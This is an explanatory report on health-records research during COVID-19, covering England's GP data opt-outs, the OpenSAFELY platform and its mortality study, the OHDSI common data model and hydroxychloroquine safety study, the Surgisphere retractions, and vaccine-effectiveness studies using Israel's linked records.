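In the month to 30 June 2021, 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out, raising the share of England's population that had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%, according to *NHS national data opt-outs*. Many of them presumably wanted to stop the collection, which this opt-out would not have done, though it did withdraw their data from other research.

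Researchers worry that opt-outs shrink their samples and distort their results in ways they can't predict. When 5% of people opt out, the distortion is usually small. If a disease affects 1% of the people who stay in and 2% of those who opt out, the true rate is 1.05% and researchers will measure 1%. The problem is more serious for rare diseases, and for places or age groups where many more people opt out. Among people aged 40 to 49, the opt-out rate doubled in a month, to 6%.

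The researchers also had a good case for the scheme itself, because the old system depended on practices agreeing one by one, which was slow and left gaps. The government made a weaker case. Churchill (2021), then a health minister, wrote to family doctors in *GP Data for Planning and Research* that the dexamethasone discovery could not have been made without data from their practices. That is probably an exaggeration, because the finding rested on deaths among hospital patients.

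In a letter dated 19 July, Churchill dropped the start date, which the government had already postponed to September. Collection would begin only when patients could have uploaded data deleted, NHS Digital had cleared the backlog of opt-outs, researchers could analyse the records on a secure platform, and a campaign had informed the public about the scheme. The National Data Guardian, the official who speaks for patients on the use of their data, welcomed the delay and warned that people may withdraw their support if they feel others are making decisions without their knowledge. The scheme was still on hold in July 2023, according to Understanding Patient Data, a group that works on public trust in health data.

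The critics were right about the safeguards, and the government's conditions included most of what they had asked for. None of the conditions would prevent useful research, but waiting for them delayed researchers by at least two years. Before the dispute, England had shared records under the emergency notices for more than a year, and fewer than 3% of people had opted out. The low opt-out rate may mean that the public accepted emergency sharing, or only that few people knew about it.

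The dispute is awkward for supporters of research preparedness, because they recommend setting up national collections of records in quiet periods. The strongest argument for the emergency notices was that there was no time to ask patients. That argument does not apply to preparation for an emergency that may be years away, because there is time to tell patients and let them refuse.

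## Spring 2020: OpenSAFELY and analysis inside the record system

One of the government's conditions for restarting the 2021 collection was that researchers could analyse the records on a secure platform. England already had such a platform for COVID-19 studies, called OpenSAFELY, which let researchers run their code on family doctors' records without seeing the records themselves. A group mainly from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and a University of Oxford data team, now called the Bennett Institute, had built it in spring 2020 on behalf of NHS England. They worked with TPP, a company that supplies record software to about 40% of England's family doctors' practices.

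TPP keeps the records of those practices, covering 24 million patients, in its own data centre. Researchers would normally have asked for a copy of some of these records, but the OpenSAFELY team put its analysis software in the data centre instead.

### From a question to a released table

Doctors record diagnoses and prescriptions as standard codes. To find out whether people with severe asthma are more likely to die of COVID-19, a researcher first needs a list of every code that means asthma, called a codelist, and another for steroid tablets. OpenSAFELY's first study counted people as having severe asthma if they had an asthma diagnosis and a prescription for steroid tablets in the past year.

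The researcher then writes a description of the dataset, with one row for each patient and columns for age, sex, asthma and date of death. The software uses this description to generate dummy data, which are rows of invented patients with the right columns. A dummy patient of 25 may be as likely to die as one of 90, so any result is meaningless, but the researcher can use the rows to test whether the code works, as OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* explains.

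Once it does, the researcher puts it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and asks the platform to run it. The code runs in TPP's data centre, where it builds the real dataset and analyses it. Dates of death come from death certificates held by the Office for National Statistics. The platform links them to the medical records without names, using an ID calculated from each patient's NHS number, the health service's unique identifier. The same number always gives the same ID, so a program can match a person's records without access to the number.

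The researcher can view the resulting tables and graphs on a secure screen, but not the rows of data behind them. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), at least two people check each output before it is released to make sure it reveals nothing about an individual, and these checkers must first pass an exam.

Checking is difficult because readers can sometimes work out a number that a table leaves blank. The team's preliminary results for the government's scientific advisers, *OpenSAFELY* (2020), omitted the number of intensive care patients with liver disease because it was small. But they included the total, 1,098, and the number without liver disease, 1,093, so readers could subtract to get five. That did no harm here, since 114,796 people in the data had liver disease, but the same mistake in a table for one small town might identify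 somebody.

OpenSAFELY keeps a permanent public log of every release and of who ran which code on the records and when. Researchers must publish their code when they publish their results or within 12 months of first running it on real data, whichever comes first. The Bennett Institute added the log in late 2020, partly because privacy campaigners asked for it. During the first study, before the log existed, the safeguard was that only two of the authors could run code.

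The study's released table shows 291,670 adults with severe asthma, of whom 335 died. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and many other factors, their death rate was about 13% higher than that of people without asthma.

### Comparison with sending out extracts

When researchers work from extracts, each team gets its own copy of part of the records. The copies are pseudonymised, but someone who knows a patient's age, town and the month of an operation may still be able to find that patient's row. Somebody could also lose or misuse a copy. Many secure platforms avoid this by keeping the data in one place, but they still let researchers browse individual rows through a remote desktop. OpenSAFELY does not let researchers take extracts or browse rows.

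This protects patients well against curious or careless researchers. It does not reduce the risk at TPP, which holds the full records anyway, and it leaves some of the work of protecting patients to the people who check the results.

Extracts are slow to get because each needs its own agreement, and they start going out of date immediately. TPP's version of the OpenSAFELY database is rebuilt every week, and one set of agreements can serve many studies. A team from outside the founding group got ethics approval on 17 August 2021 and began its analysis on 8 September, according to *Evaluation of the impact of COVID-19 pandemic on hospital admission*. But the analysis can take longer, because researchers have to debug their code without seeing the data that caused the errors. They also can't tell from dummy data whether enough real patients have a condition to make it worth studying.

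The advantage in reproducibility is clearer. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that fewer than 0.5% of medical papers shared their analysis code. All 59 OpenSAFELY papers published by January 2024 shared theirs. When other researchers tried to repeat one study of health records, their sample differed in size by 26%, partly because the original paper did not list the codes it used to identify chronic lung disease.

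Researchers who work from extracts could also publish their code, but this is easier on OpenSAFELY because its users write code outside the secure area. The code therefore can't contain anything about real patients, and nobody has to check it before release. Outsiders can rerun a published analysis on dummy data, which shows that the code works but not that the published numbers are right. Even approved researchers may not be able to reproduce those numbers exactly, because patients change practices and doctors correct old entries between weekly rebuilds of the database.

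### The 17-million-patient study

In the first OpenSAFELY study, Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) followed 17,278,392 adults from 1 February to 6 May 2020. They counted 10,926 deaths with COVID-19 anywhere on the death certificate, about one for every 1,580 adults. Unlike ISARIC's hospital study, theirs covered all adults at TPP's practices, whether or not they had caught the virus.

The researchers used Cox regression, a standard method for comparing death rates over time. The hazard is the rate at which people who are still alive die on a given day. The model assumes that for each person

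hazard on day t = h(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h(t) is a baseline that everyone in the same area shares, the x's are the person's characteristics and the b's are the weights that the regression estimates. If x₁ is 1 for men and 0 for women, a man's hazard is exp(b₁) times that of a woman who is otherwise the same. That number is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means twice the death rate.

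The method estimates the weights by comparing each person who died with everyone else in the area who was alive on the day of the death. If an area had equal numbers of men and women, alike in everything else, a hazard ratio of 1.59 for men would mean that 61% of the people who died were men. The method suits an epidemic because the baseline cancels out of these comparisons, so researchers don't need to know how fast the virus was spreading in each area.

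| Group | Compared with | Ratio adjusted for age and sex | Fully adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval of the fully adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 1.78 | 1.59 | 1.53–1.65 |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 50–59 | 38.29 | 20.60 | 18.70–22.68 |
| Most deprived fifth | Least deprived fifth | 2.11 | 1.79 | 1.68–1.91 |
| Black people | White people | 1.88 | 1.48 | 1.29–1.69 |
| South Asian people | White people | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.32–1.58 |
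| Current smokers | People who never smoked | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.82–0.97 |

Before any adjustment, men in the study died at 1.3 times the women's rate. Adjusting for age raised the ratio to 1.78, because more of the women were very old. Also adjusting for illnesses and other characteristics lowered it to 1.59.

A group with a large ratio can still have a small risk of death. Even among people aged 80 or over, 0.67% of men and 0.44% of women died of COVID-19 within 90 days. The ratios also combine the chance of catching the virus with the chance of dying from it, so they can't show whether a group was more exposed or more vulnerable. Some ratios changed during the study; for deaths up to 6 April, the ratio for the most deprived fifth was only 1.41.

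### From the May preprint to the July paper

Williamson and colleagues posted a first version of the study on 7 May. Two months later, *Nature* published a second version, which covered almost twice as many deaths and gave some quite different estimates.

| | May preprint | July paper |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | In hospital, after a positive test, to 25 April | COVID-19 on the death certificate, to 6 May |
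| Number of deaths | 5,683 | 10,926 |
| Men | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| Aged 80 or over | More than 12 | 20.60 |
| Black people | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| Asian people (South Asian in July) | 1.62 | 1.45 |
| Most deprived fifth | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The new definition added people who died at home or in care homes, and people whose doctors suspected COVID-19 but had no test result. If the July analysis stops at 6 April, it gives 1.89 for men and 14.7 for people aged 80 or over, much closer to the preprint's figures. So most of the change probably came from later deaths outside hospital, many of them in care homes, where most residents are very old women.

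The preliminary results that the government's advisers received on 28 April were rougher still, with two pairs of labels apparently swapped. The first table lists 2,562 deaths among women and 1,447 among men, although the second puts men's risk at about twice women's. The numbers of Black people and people of mixed ethnicity also match the July paper only when swapped. The ratio of 1.68 labelled as Black people's was therefore probably for people of mixed ethnicity, and the 1.78 labelled as theirs was probably for Black people. The mistake hardly mattered here, because both ratios supported the same conclusion.

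### London and missing ethnicity

Only 17% of London's practices used TPP's software, although London had many of the early cases. The researchers compared people only with others in the same area, so London's low coverage does not by itself bias the ratios. But London had little influence on the overall ratios, and its own may have been different.

Andrews, Schultze and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSAFELY*, later checked how well TPP's patients represent England. TPP covered under 20% of the population in London and 90% in the East of England, but its patients were very close to the national averages for age, sex and deprivation. The share in each broad ethnic group was within one percentage point of the national figure, but a small group can be that close and still be heavily underrepresented. Caribbean people made up 0.6% of TPP's patients with a recorded ethnicity and 1.1% of the population,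 so the data contained about half as many as a representative sample would.

Ethnicity was missing for 26% of the people in the first study. Williamson and colleagues estimated the ethnic differences from the 12.7 million people whose ethnicity was recorded, then repeated the analysis after filling in the missing entries with statistical estimates based on regional population figures. The ratio for Black people rose from 1.48 to 1.53, so the missing entries probably didn't distort the result much. Andrews and colleagues reduced the share of people with missing ethnicity to 9.4% by adding hospital data.

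### Why smoking looked protective

The preprint's fully adjusted ratio for current smokers was 0.88, and its discussion referred to "a slight protective effect". Some readers on Twitter believed this. In *Response to Goldeacre et al. (OpenSAFELY Collaborative)*, Westreich, van Smeden and Edwards (2020) objected that readers would inevitably interpret every ratio in the table as a causal effect. This error is called the Table 2 fallacy because papers usually print such results in their second table.

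To estimate the effect of smoking on the risk of death, researchers should adjust for things that influence both smoking and death, such as age. They should not adjust for lung disease that smoking causes, because that removes part of the harm they are trying to measure. In an invented example, lung disease doubles a person's risk of dying from 10 to 20 in 10,000, and smoking does harm only by causing lung disease, which 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have. The average risk is then 12 in 10,000 for smokers and 10.5 for non-smokers, a ratio of 1.14. But smokers with lung disease have the same risk as non-smokers with it, and smokers without lung disease have the same risk as non-smokers without it, so an analysis that adjusts for lung disease will give a ratio of 1 and make smoking look harmless.

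The real data showed a similar pattern. The ratio for smokers was 1.14 after adjusting for age and sex, 0.98 after adding chronic lung disease alone, and 0.89 after adding everything else. In July, Williamson and colleagues reported another analysis that adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity. It gave a ratio of 1.07 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.18), so smoking probably made little difference either way.

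The ratio fell below 1, perhaps because some smokers had quit when they became ill and so counted as former smokers. A simple example like mine can't produce a ratio below 1.

A single ratio can also hide opposite patterns. High blood pressure had a fully adjusted ratio of 0.89 overall, but the ratio was 3.10 for people under 40 and 0.73 for those over 80.

In *Response to comments on Wiliamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, the researchers agreed that nobody should interpret the ratios as causal and said they had only set out to describe who was dying. Peter Tennant, a health data scientist at Leeds, told the Science Media Centre in *expert reaction to paper from OpenSAFELY platform quantifying clinical and demographic risk* that he was not sure we could learn anything from the results without a causal interpretation.

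That goes too far, because a government deciding whom to protect first needs to know who is dying, even if nobody knows why. But the ratios adjusted only for age and sex show this better than the fully adjusted ones, which compare people who are alike in a dozen other ways. The researchers' defence therefore supports the age- and sex-adjusted ratios in their table, which got less attention.

They also went beyond description when they wrote that existing illness and deprivation explained only a small part of the higher risk among ethnic minorities. By their own figures, adjustment cut the excess risk of Black people from 88% to 48%, or by nearly half, and that of South Asian people by about a third. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality during the first two waves*, a later study of 29 million adults, was more careful. It measured inequality with age-adjusted ratios, then added geography,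 social circumstances and health in turn to see how much of the difference each group of factors accounted for.

### What had been prepared

Nobody had planned OpenSAFELY before March 2020, though it could easily pass for a success of research preparedness. According to Morley (2021), *OpenSAFELY*, the Oxford team had the idea at a meeting on 17 March and, with colleagues in London, wrote to the health department and NHS England the next day. On 20 March they raised it in the last ten minutes of a call with TPP about something else, and TPP agreed. They wrote the first code on 31 March, after the emergency notices had provided a legal basis, and had ethics approval and all the data agreements by 14 April.

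The Bennett Institute says the work took 42 days, and the University of Oxford says five weeks in *OpenSAFELY delivers urgent results during the global COVID-19 emergency*. The preprint came out 51 days after the meeting and 37 days after the first code. Set-up took less time, four to six weeks from the meeting, because the team got usable data at some point between the approvals on 14 April and the results it gave the advisers on 28 April.

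| Part of readiness | In place before 2020 | Added in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan | Codelists from earlier research, including one for people at high risk from influenza | The study design and the remaining codelists |
| Permission | The 2002 regulations | The notices, ethics approval and data agreements |
| Data | Coded records, the NHS number and death registration | The platform, and a new system for reporting hospital deaths |
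| Staff and money | Two experienced research teams and TPP's engineers | TPP's unpaid help, but no dedicated funding |

Nobody could have produced the older parts of OpenSAFELY in a hurry. Family doctors had used TPP's software since 1998, and had typed in diagnoses, prescriptions and test results for their own purposes. OpenSAFELY therefore needed nobody to collect data by hand, whereas ISARIC needed more than 2,000 people. But researchers could not fill gaps that doctors had left years earlier, such as the missing ethnicities.

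The people also had relevant experience. The Oxford team had 12 members, including software developers who understood health research, and the London group had worked with raw patient records for more than a decade. Researchers had used TPP data in earlier studies. The agreement of 20 March was improvised, but TPP already knew the people who asked for it.

The delay in including EMIS, England's other large supplier, shows how much depended on that. In the April results, the team said it was already adding the records of more than 30 million EMIS patients. It completed the first analysis across both suppliers almost ten months later, on 19 February 2021, although it had a working platform, published code and a legal basis. Part of the delay was technical, because the two companies organise their records differently. Morley does not say how much was due to negotiation or lack of money.

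Having the platform ready in 2019 would have brought this study forward by only about two weeks, because researchers can't tell who is most at risk until enough people have died. By 6 April the data included 2,816 deaths, enough to give broadly similar results. Allowing a week or so for death certificates to arrive, the team could have reported in mid-April instead of on 28 April. The weeks between were among the worst of the first wave, but the government had already told the people it considered most vulnerable to stay at home.

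The gain was larger for later work. Within nine days of the start of vaccination in December 2020, the team had live figures on who was getting the vaccine, according to the Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026). The figures showed lower uptake among Black people and people with severe mental illness early enough for the health service to act. By then OpenSAFELY was prepared infrastructure, but only for COVID-19, because the government allowed only research related to that disease on it until 2025.

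## 2020: OHDSI, common data models and studies across many countries

OpenSAFELY could run one program on 24 million people's records because one company stored them all in the same format. Researchers studying several countries at once can't rely on a shared format, because doctors use different software and different codes for the same illness. Hospitals also often can't send patients' records abroad.

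OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), a research network formed in 2014, deals with this through a common data model, a shared table structure and vocabulary called OMOP after the American partnership that first developed it. Each institution converts a copy of its records to OMOP and keeps the copy on its own computers. It has to do this before it can join a study, so most of the work comes long before anyone has a research question.

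### One patient in the common data model

An invented American patient's record lists atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), a prescription for paracetamol and a blood glucose test. The hospital's programmers translate each entry into a standard concept, the one term the whole network uses for it, and put it in the table for that kind of entry. The codes below come from Blacketer's *The Common Data Model* and Ostropolets's description of the network's vocabularies.

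| Entry | In the hospital's own system | Standard concept | OMOP table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 427.31, from an American list of diagnoses | Atrial fibrillation, SNOMED code 49436004 | Condition occurrence |
| Prescription | 69842087651, an American package code | Paracetamol tablet, RxNorm code 313782 | Drug exposure |
| Laboratory result | The laboratory's own name for the test, with a value and a unit | Blood glucose, from the LOINC list | Measurement |

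SNOMED, RxNorm and LOINC are existing code lists for illnesses, drugs and laboratory tests. A British family doctor might have recorded the same heart problem as G573000, a code from an older British list. Programmers there map that code to the same SNOMED concept, so one program finds both patients. A program that searched for the original codes could easily go wrong, because the same code can mean different things in different lists. In three American lists, 011 means tuberculosis, a hospital stay and a group of nervous system tumours, respectively.

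Every row also has a patient number and a date, so the program can put events in order and, for example, find people who had a heart attack within 30 days of starting a drug. The original code stays in the row so local researchers can check the translation. Some entries are partly guesswork. If the patient received a 30-day supply on 6 January, the programmers enter 5 February as the end of treatment, although nobody knows whether she took the tablets.

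### Pooling results without pooling patients

In a distributed research network, the study team writes a protocol and one analysis program and sends both to every institution that wants to take part. Staff there obtain local approval, run the program on their own OMOP tables, and send back only counts and estimates, so the patients' records stay at the institution.

The team then combines the estimates. The simplest method is to average the logarithms of the hazard ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If y is the logarithm of a database's hazard ratio and s is its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it is, then

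pooled y = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …), where each w = 1/s²

Suppose one database gives a ratio of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and another gives 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2. The weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled ratio is about 1.25.

An average is useful only if the databases roughly agree. Statisticians check this with I², the share of variation between the estimates that exceeds what chance would produce. In this example I² is zero. If the second database had given 2.0 instead, I² would be 81%, and the pooled ratio of 1.33 would describe neither database well.

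### The study-a-thon of March 2020

The pandemic forced OHDSI's European members to cancel a meeting planned for Oxford in late March 2020. They instead held an online "study-a-thon" from 26 to 29 March, in which volunteers designed and ran studies together. Ryan, a researcher at the drug company Janssen and one of the network's leaders, counted 351 participants from 30 countries (Ryan 2020). In 88 hours they drafted nine protocols and released 13 analysis programs, according to OHDSI's *88 Hours*.

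Much of the groundwork had been done earlier. The organisers had already asked governments and health agencies which questions were most urgent, and the vocabulary team had added codes for COVID-19. Ryan credited the previous 88 months of work. Of the four parts of readiness, the network already had data and staff, and it wrote the study plans in days.

The databases had very few COVID-19 patients, though, because the epidemic outside Asia was only weeks old. EHDEN's *OHDSI uses healthcare data to inform COVID-19 healthcare decisions* mentions 37 databases with some. One question, how safe hydroxychloroquine was, could be studied without COVID-19 patients. Doctors were prescribing the drug for COVID-19, often with the antibiotic azithromycin, after a small French study had reported good results. People with rheumatoid arthritis had taken it for years, so their records could show how safe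 it was.

The team entered the study in the EU's public register on 3 April, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Hydroxychloroquine safety and potential efficacy as an antiviral prophylaxis* (2020). A week later, 15 days after the study-a-thon began, they posted their results as a preprint, Lane, Weaver and colleagues (2020), *Safety of hydroxychloroquine, alone and in combination with azithromycin*. On 23 April the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, cited the preprint in a warning about hydroxychloroquine's side effects, The Free Press Journal reported.

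### The hydroxychloroquine study

In the published version, *Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin*, Lane, Weaver and colleagues (2020) used data on 956,374 users of hydroxychloroquine from 14 databases in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and the United States.

People who take a drug for arthritis are sicker than people who take nothing, so Lane and colleagues compared hydroxychloroquine users with 310,350 people who took sulfasalazine, another arthritis drug. To study hydroxychloroquine combined with azithromycin, they compared 323,122 people who took both with 351,956 who took hydroxychloroquine and amoxicillin, a different antibiotic. They looked for 16 serious side effects over 30 days, about as long as a COVID-19 treatment might last, and again for as long as people stayed on the drug.

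Doctors tend to give the two arthritis drugs to different kinds of patients. In one large American database, 8.9% of sulfasalazine users had psoriasis, compared with 3.0% of hydroxychloroquine users. To adjust for such differences, the team estimated each patient's **propensity score**, the probability that the patient would get one drug rather than the other, given everything in their record before treatment. They sorted patients into five groups with similar scores and compared the drugs within each group. Before this step, 82.0% of the hydroxychloroquine users and 74.3% of the sulfasalazine users in that database were women. Afterwards, the figures were 80.1% and 79.7%.

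Propensity scores can only balance what doctors have written down. To look for hidden differences, the team used **negative control outcomes**, which are events that neither drug could plausibly cause, such as an ingrown toenail. If users of one drug seem to get more ingrown toenails, something other than the drug is distorting the comparison. The team measured these false effects across a list of such outcomes and used them to correct the study's estimates and confidence intervals.

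They also ran a **self-controlled case series**, which compares each person's time on the drug with the same person's time off it. Differences between people that don't change over time, such as their genes, therefore can't bias the comparison.

| Comparison | Outcome | Pooled hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine or sulfasalazine, 30 days | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 1.36 | 0.51–3.63 |
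| The same, for as long as treatment lasted | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 1.65 | 1.12–2.44 |
| Hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin or with amoxicillin, 30 days | Death from heart or circulatory disease | 2.19 | 1.22–3.95 |
| The same | Heart failure | 1.22 | 1.02–1.45 |
| The same | Chest pain or angina | 1.15 | 1.05–1.26 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that hydroxychloroquine alone carried no extra short-term risk compared with sulfasalazine, but that adding azithromycin was dangerous for the heart.

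The first conclusion holds for common side effects but is weaker for deaths, because few of the databases record the cause of death reliably. The 30-day comparison used only two American databases, with 25 deaths among 83,308 hydroxychloroquine users and fewer than ten among 31,738 sulfasalazine users. The confidence interval runs from half the risk to more than three times the risk. In the long-term comparison, the unadjusted death rate was higher with hydroxychloroquine in the two American databases but lower in the British one.

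The azithromycin result rests on 79 deaths, 64 of them in the US veterans' database. Doctors also gave azithromycin more often to people with acute respiratory disease (62.5% compared with 50.7% in one database, before adjustment). Some of those people may have been more seriously ill in ways the records don't show. The result was still a good reason for caution, because both drugs were already known to affect heart rhythm. *Hydroxychloroquine Does Not Increase the Risk of Cardiac Arrhythmia*, a Taiwanese cohort study, found no extra rhythm problems when patients took hydroxychloroquine with antibiotics of azithromycin's class. However, the study had only 3,575 patients in each group and did not compare deaths.

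None of this could show whether hydroxychloroquine worked against COVID-19, which the randomised RECOVERY trial determined in June. People with arthritis also usually took lower doses than COVID-19 patients.

### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a much more direct study of hydroxychloroquine. According to FDAnews' *Lancet, NEJM Retract COVID-19 Studies for Suspect Data*, it covered 96,032 people in hospital with COVID-19 on six continents, including 14,888 who had received hydroxychloroquine or a closely related drug. The paper reported no benefit for treated patients, and more deaths and heart rhythm problems among them. The data came from a company called Surgisphere, whose founder was one of the authors. According to Research Professional News' *Papers in Lancet and NEJM retracted over data access issues*, WHO paused its own hydroxychloroquine trial because of the paper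 and restarted it on 3 June.

Other researchers soon noticed that the numbers were implausible. Surgisphere claimed more patients from its hospitals in Britain and Turkey than had been hospitalised in those countries in total, according to the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit. More than 180 scientists signed an open letter asking where the data came from (TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*).

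The co-authors from outside the company then commissioned an independent review. Surgisphere refused to share the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or its audit report, saying this would breach confidentiality. On 4 June the outside co-authors withdrew the paper in Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, because they could no longer vouch for the data. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper, on blood pressure drugs, the same day.

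Surgisphere's excuse had some basis, since hospitals do forbid companies to pass on patients' records, and OHDSI's partners don't hand theirs over either. But in a distributed network, nobody needs to move the records to check a result. The reviewers could have sent the hospitals a program to run. To do that, they would have needed the hospitals' names, and a hospital that had never supplied any data could have told them so.

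Lane and colleagues named all 14 of their databases and published the protocol, the code and the number of patients in each database. Anyone could compare those numbers with what was known about each country, as critics did when they caught Surgisphere. The detailed results from each database are also on a public OHDSI website, *Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin*.

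Even with these checks, outsiders have to trust each institution about what is in its own records. If one of 14 databases contained false data, its results would probably stand out from the others, but that only helps when many databases can answer the question, and only two could for deaths with azithromycin.

### What the conversion loses

When OMOP has no exact equivalent for a local code, programmers map it to a more general concept, as Vanderbilt HIPLAB's *Mapping of Concepts* explains. For example, a hospital's code for atrial fibrillation that began after heart surgery might become plain atrial fibrillation in the standard tables. This wouldn't affect a study of all atrial fibrillation, but a study of surgical complications would miss these patients unless its program used the original codes, and that program would no longer run unchanged everywhere. Codes with no match get the concept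 number 0.

Converting records also can't add information that the original database lacks. Family doctors' databases usually lack hospital events, and few American insurance databases have reliable dates of death. Some people appear in more than one American database, but nobody can tell how many because the network can't link records between institutions. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap makes their confidence intervals too narrow.

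A study can only include institutions that have already converted their records. In April 2020 OHDSI had 152 databases in 18 countries, by Ryan's count, but the hydroxychloroquine study covered only six of those countries, all rich. This was tolerable for a question about an old drug, but it would matter much more for a new disease, because the first patients may be in a country with no converted records.

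### How fast the networks are now

OHDSI has since grown a great deal. Ryan (2025), in *OHDSI 2025 Year in Review*, counted 544 data sources in 54 countries, with 974 million patient records. He treats these as unique patients and estimates that they make up 12% of the world's population. That estimate is probably too high, because the network can't detect people who appear in several databases.

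In 2022, EMA set up its own network, DARWIN EU, which uses OMOP. By February 2026 it had 40 partners in 18 European countries, with records of more than 250 million people, according to EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*. By EMA's count, it has delivered about 110 studies. One covered more than 40,000 people taking clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells. Most cases of this side effect occurred in the first two months of treatment, and EMA's safety committee used the result when it recommended less frequent blood tests.

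DARWIN EU's studies have not become faster as the network has grown. The median study took 4.8 months from protocol approval to results in the year to February 2026, up from 4 months a year earlier, when Becaris Publishing reported that the network had 30 partners. This may be partly because the studies became harder. The number of complex studies nearly doubled, and the median study used six databases instead of three. In the example epidemic at the start of this report, a study whose protocol was approved on day 0 would report after 99.9% of the cases had occurred.

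EMA asked the people who had requested completed studies whether the results had helped. Of the 27 who answered, about 30% had used them in a formal decision. EMA says regulators need results in weeks, which is impossible while each institution's board has to approve the protocol first. Local approval takes between 14 and 78 days, with a median of 23. The median understates the problem, because a study has to wait for its slowest partner or go ahead without it. If a study used six of the 40 partners, chosen at random, the chance that all six would approve it within 23 days would be about one in a hundred.

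Eight partners have now given blanket approval, which lets them join new studies without a full application each time. EMA reports that this advance approval shortens studies considerably. But approval is only part of the 4.8 months, and EMA expects few further gains in speed. The volunteers in March 2020 were much faster because they dropped their other work, which a regulator can't ask its partners to do for every question.

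Repeating a study is a more promising way to save time. EMA has rerun studies of antibiotics and of drugs for attention deficit disorder with newer data and more databases. It has also studied how much hospitals use intensive care drugs and the medicines likely to be needed in a health emergency, and it can rerun those studies when supplies look short. The definitions and the program already exist, as they would in a dormant protocol, and the partners have tested them on real records.

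## 2020 to 2022: national linked records and vaccine effectiveness

Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020, and Israel followed on 20 December. Large randomised trials had already shown that the vaccines prevented symptomatic illness, but governments soon had questions that the trials could not answer. Pfizer's trial vaccinated 21,720 people and found 95% efficacy, but its figure for severe disease was based on only ten cases, as Dagan, Barda and colleagues point out in *BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Mass Vaccination Setting* (2021).

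The trial was also too small to show much about the very old, and it accepted people with chronic illnesses only if their condition was stable. It gave the second dose three weeks after the first, whereas Britain decided to wait 12 weeks so that more people could have one dose quickly. The Alpha variant became common only after the trial had reported its results. The trial could also easily have missed rare harms. If a vaccine seriously harms three people in 100,000, a trial of this size has about an even chance of recording no cases.

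Researchers could use medical records to study how well the vaccine worked, because millions of people were getting it anyway. But they had to know when each person was vaccinated, whether that person later tested positive or went to hospital, and what other illnesses the person had. Different organisations usually hold these records. Israel, Scotland and the Nordic countries give every resident a number that appears in all these records, so researchers can join them without guessing from names and birth dates.

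### How to calculate vaccine effectiveness

Vaccine effectiveness is the proportional reduction in risk among vaccinated people:

effectiveness = (1 − risk in vaccinated people / risk in unvaccinated people) × 100%

Suppose a town has 90,000 vaccinated and 10,000 unvaccinated residents, otherwise similar. In one winter, 90 of the vaccinated and 100 of the unvaccinated go to hospital with COVID-19. The risks are 0.1% and 1%, so the vaccine is 90% effective against hospitalisation. A doctor who saw only the hospital's records would notice that nearly half the patients were vaccinated, and might conclude that the vaccine hardly worked.

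Incomplete linkage also causes errors. If a fifth of the vaccinations never reach the researchers, 18,000 vaccinated people will look unvaccinated, and 18 of them will go to hospital. The apparent risk among the unvaccinated falls to 118 in 28,000, or 0.42%, and the estimated vaccine effectiveness drops from 90% to 76%.

### Israel: imitating a trial

Clalit Health Services is the largest of Israel's four health care organisations and insures 4.7 million people, 53% of the population. It has kept its members' community and hospital records together for more than two decades and updates them daily. Dagan and colleagues used these records to emulate a target trial, meaning they described the randomised trial they would have liked to run and copied it as closely as they could.

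1. On each day from 20 December to 1 February, they listed the members who had their first dose that day.
2. They paired each of these people with an unvaccinated member of the same age, sex, neighbourhood and population group (general Jewish, Arab or ultra-Orthodox). The two also had to match on pregnancy, number of risky illnesses and past influenza vaccinations.
3. They followed both members of the pair from that day.
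4. If the unvaccinated member got vaccinated, they stopped following the pair. The newly vaccinated person could then re-enter the study with a new partner, as 86,601 people did.

Infection rates changed from week to week, so comparing people vaccinated in January with people unvaccinated in December would have been misleading. Pairing vaccinated with unvaccinated people each day meant that both groups faced the same epidemic on the same days. Matching on past influenza vaccinations helped because people who get them every year probably look after their health in other ways too.

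The strict matching left only 596,618 of the 1,163,534 eligible vaccinated people in the study. They were younger than those left out, because few older people were still unvaccinated. The average follow-up was only 15 days. The team also excluded health workers, nursing home residents and people confined to their homes, because their risks varied too much to match.

| Outcome | 14–20 days after first dose (95% confidence interval) | 7 or more days after second dose (95% confidence interval) |
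|---|---|---|
| Documented infection | 46% (40–51) | 92% (88–95) |
| Symptomatic illness | 57% (50–63) | 94% (87–98) |
| Hospital admission | 74% (56–86) | 87% (55–100) |
| Severe disease | 62% (39–80) | 92% (75–100) |
| Death | 72% (19–100) | Too few deaths |

The study had 229 severe cases, 174 of them among the unvaccinated. Among people aged 70 or over, effectiveness against infection was only 22% (interval −9% to 44%) in the third week after the first dose, but 95% after the second. By the end of the study, Alpha made up as much as 80% of Israeli virus samples, so the vaccine evidently worked against that variant too, though the team could not give a separate estimate for it. The study could not settle Britain's argument about delaying the second dose, because almost all Israelis had theirs on time.

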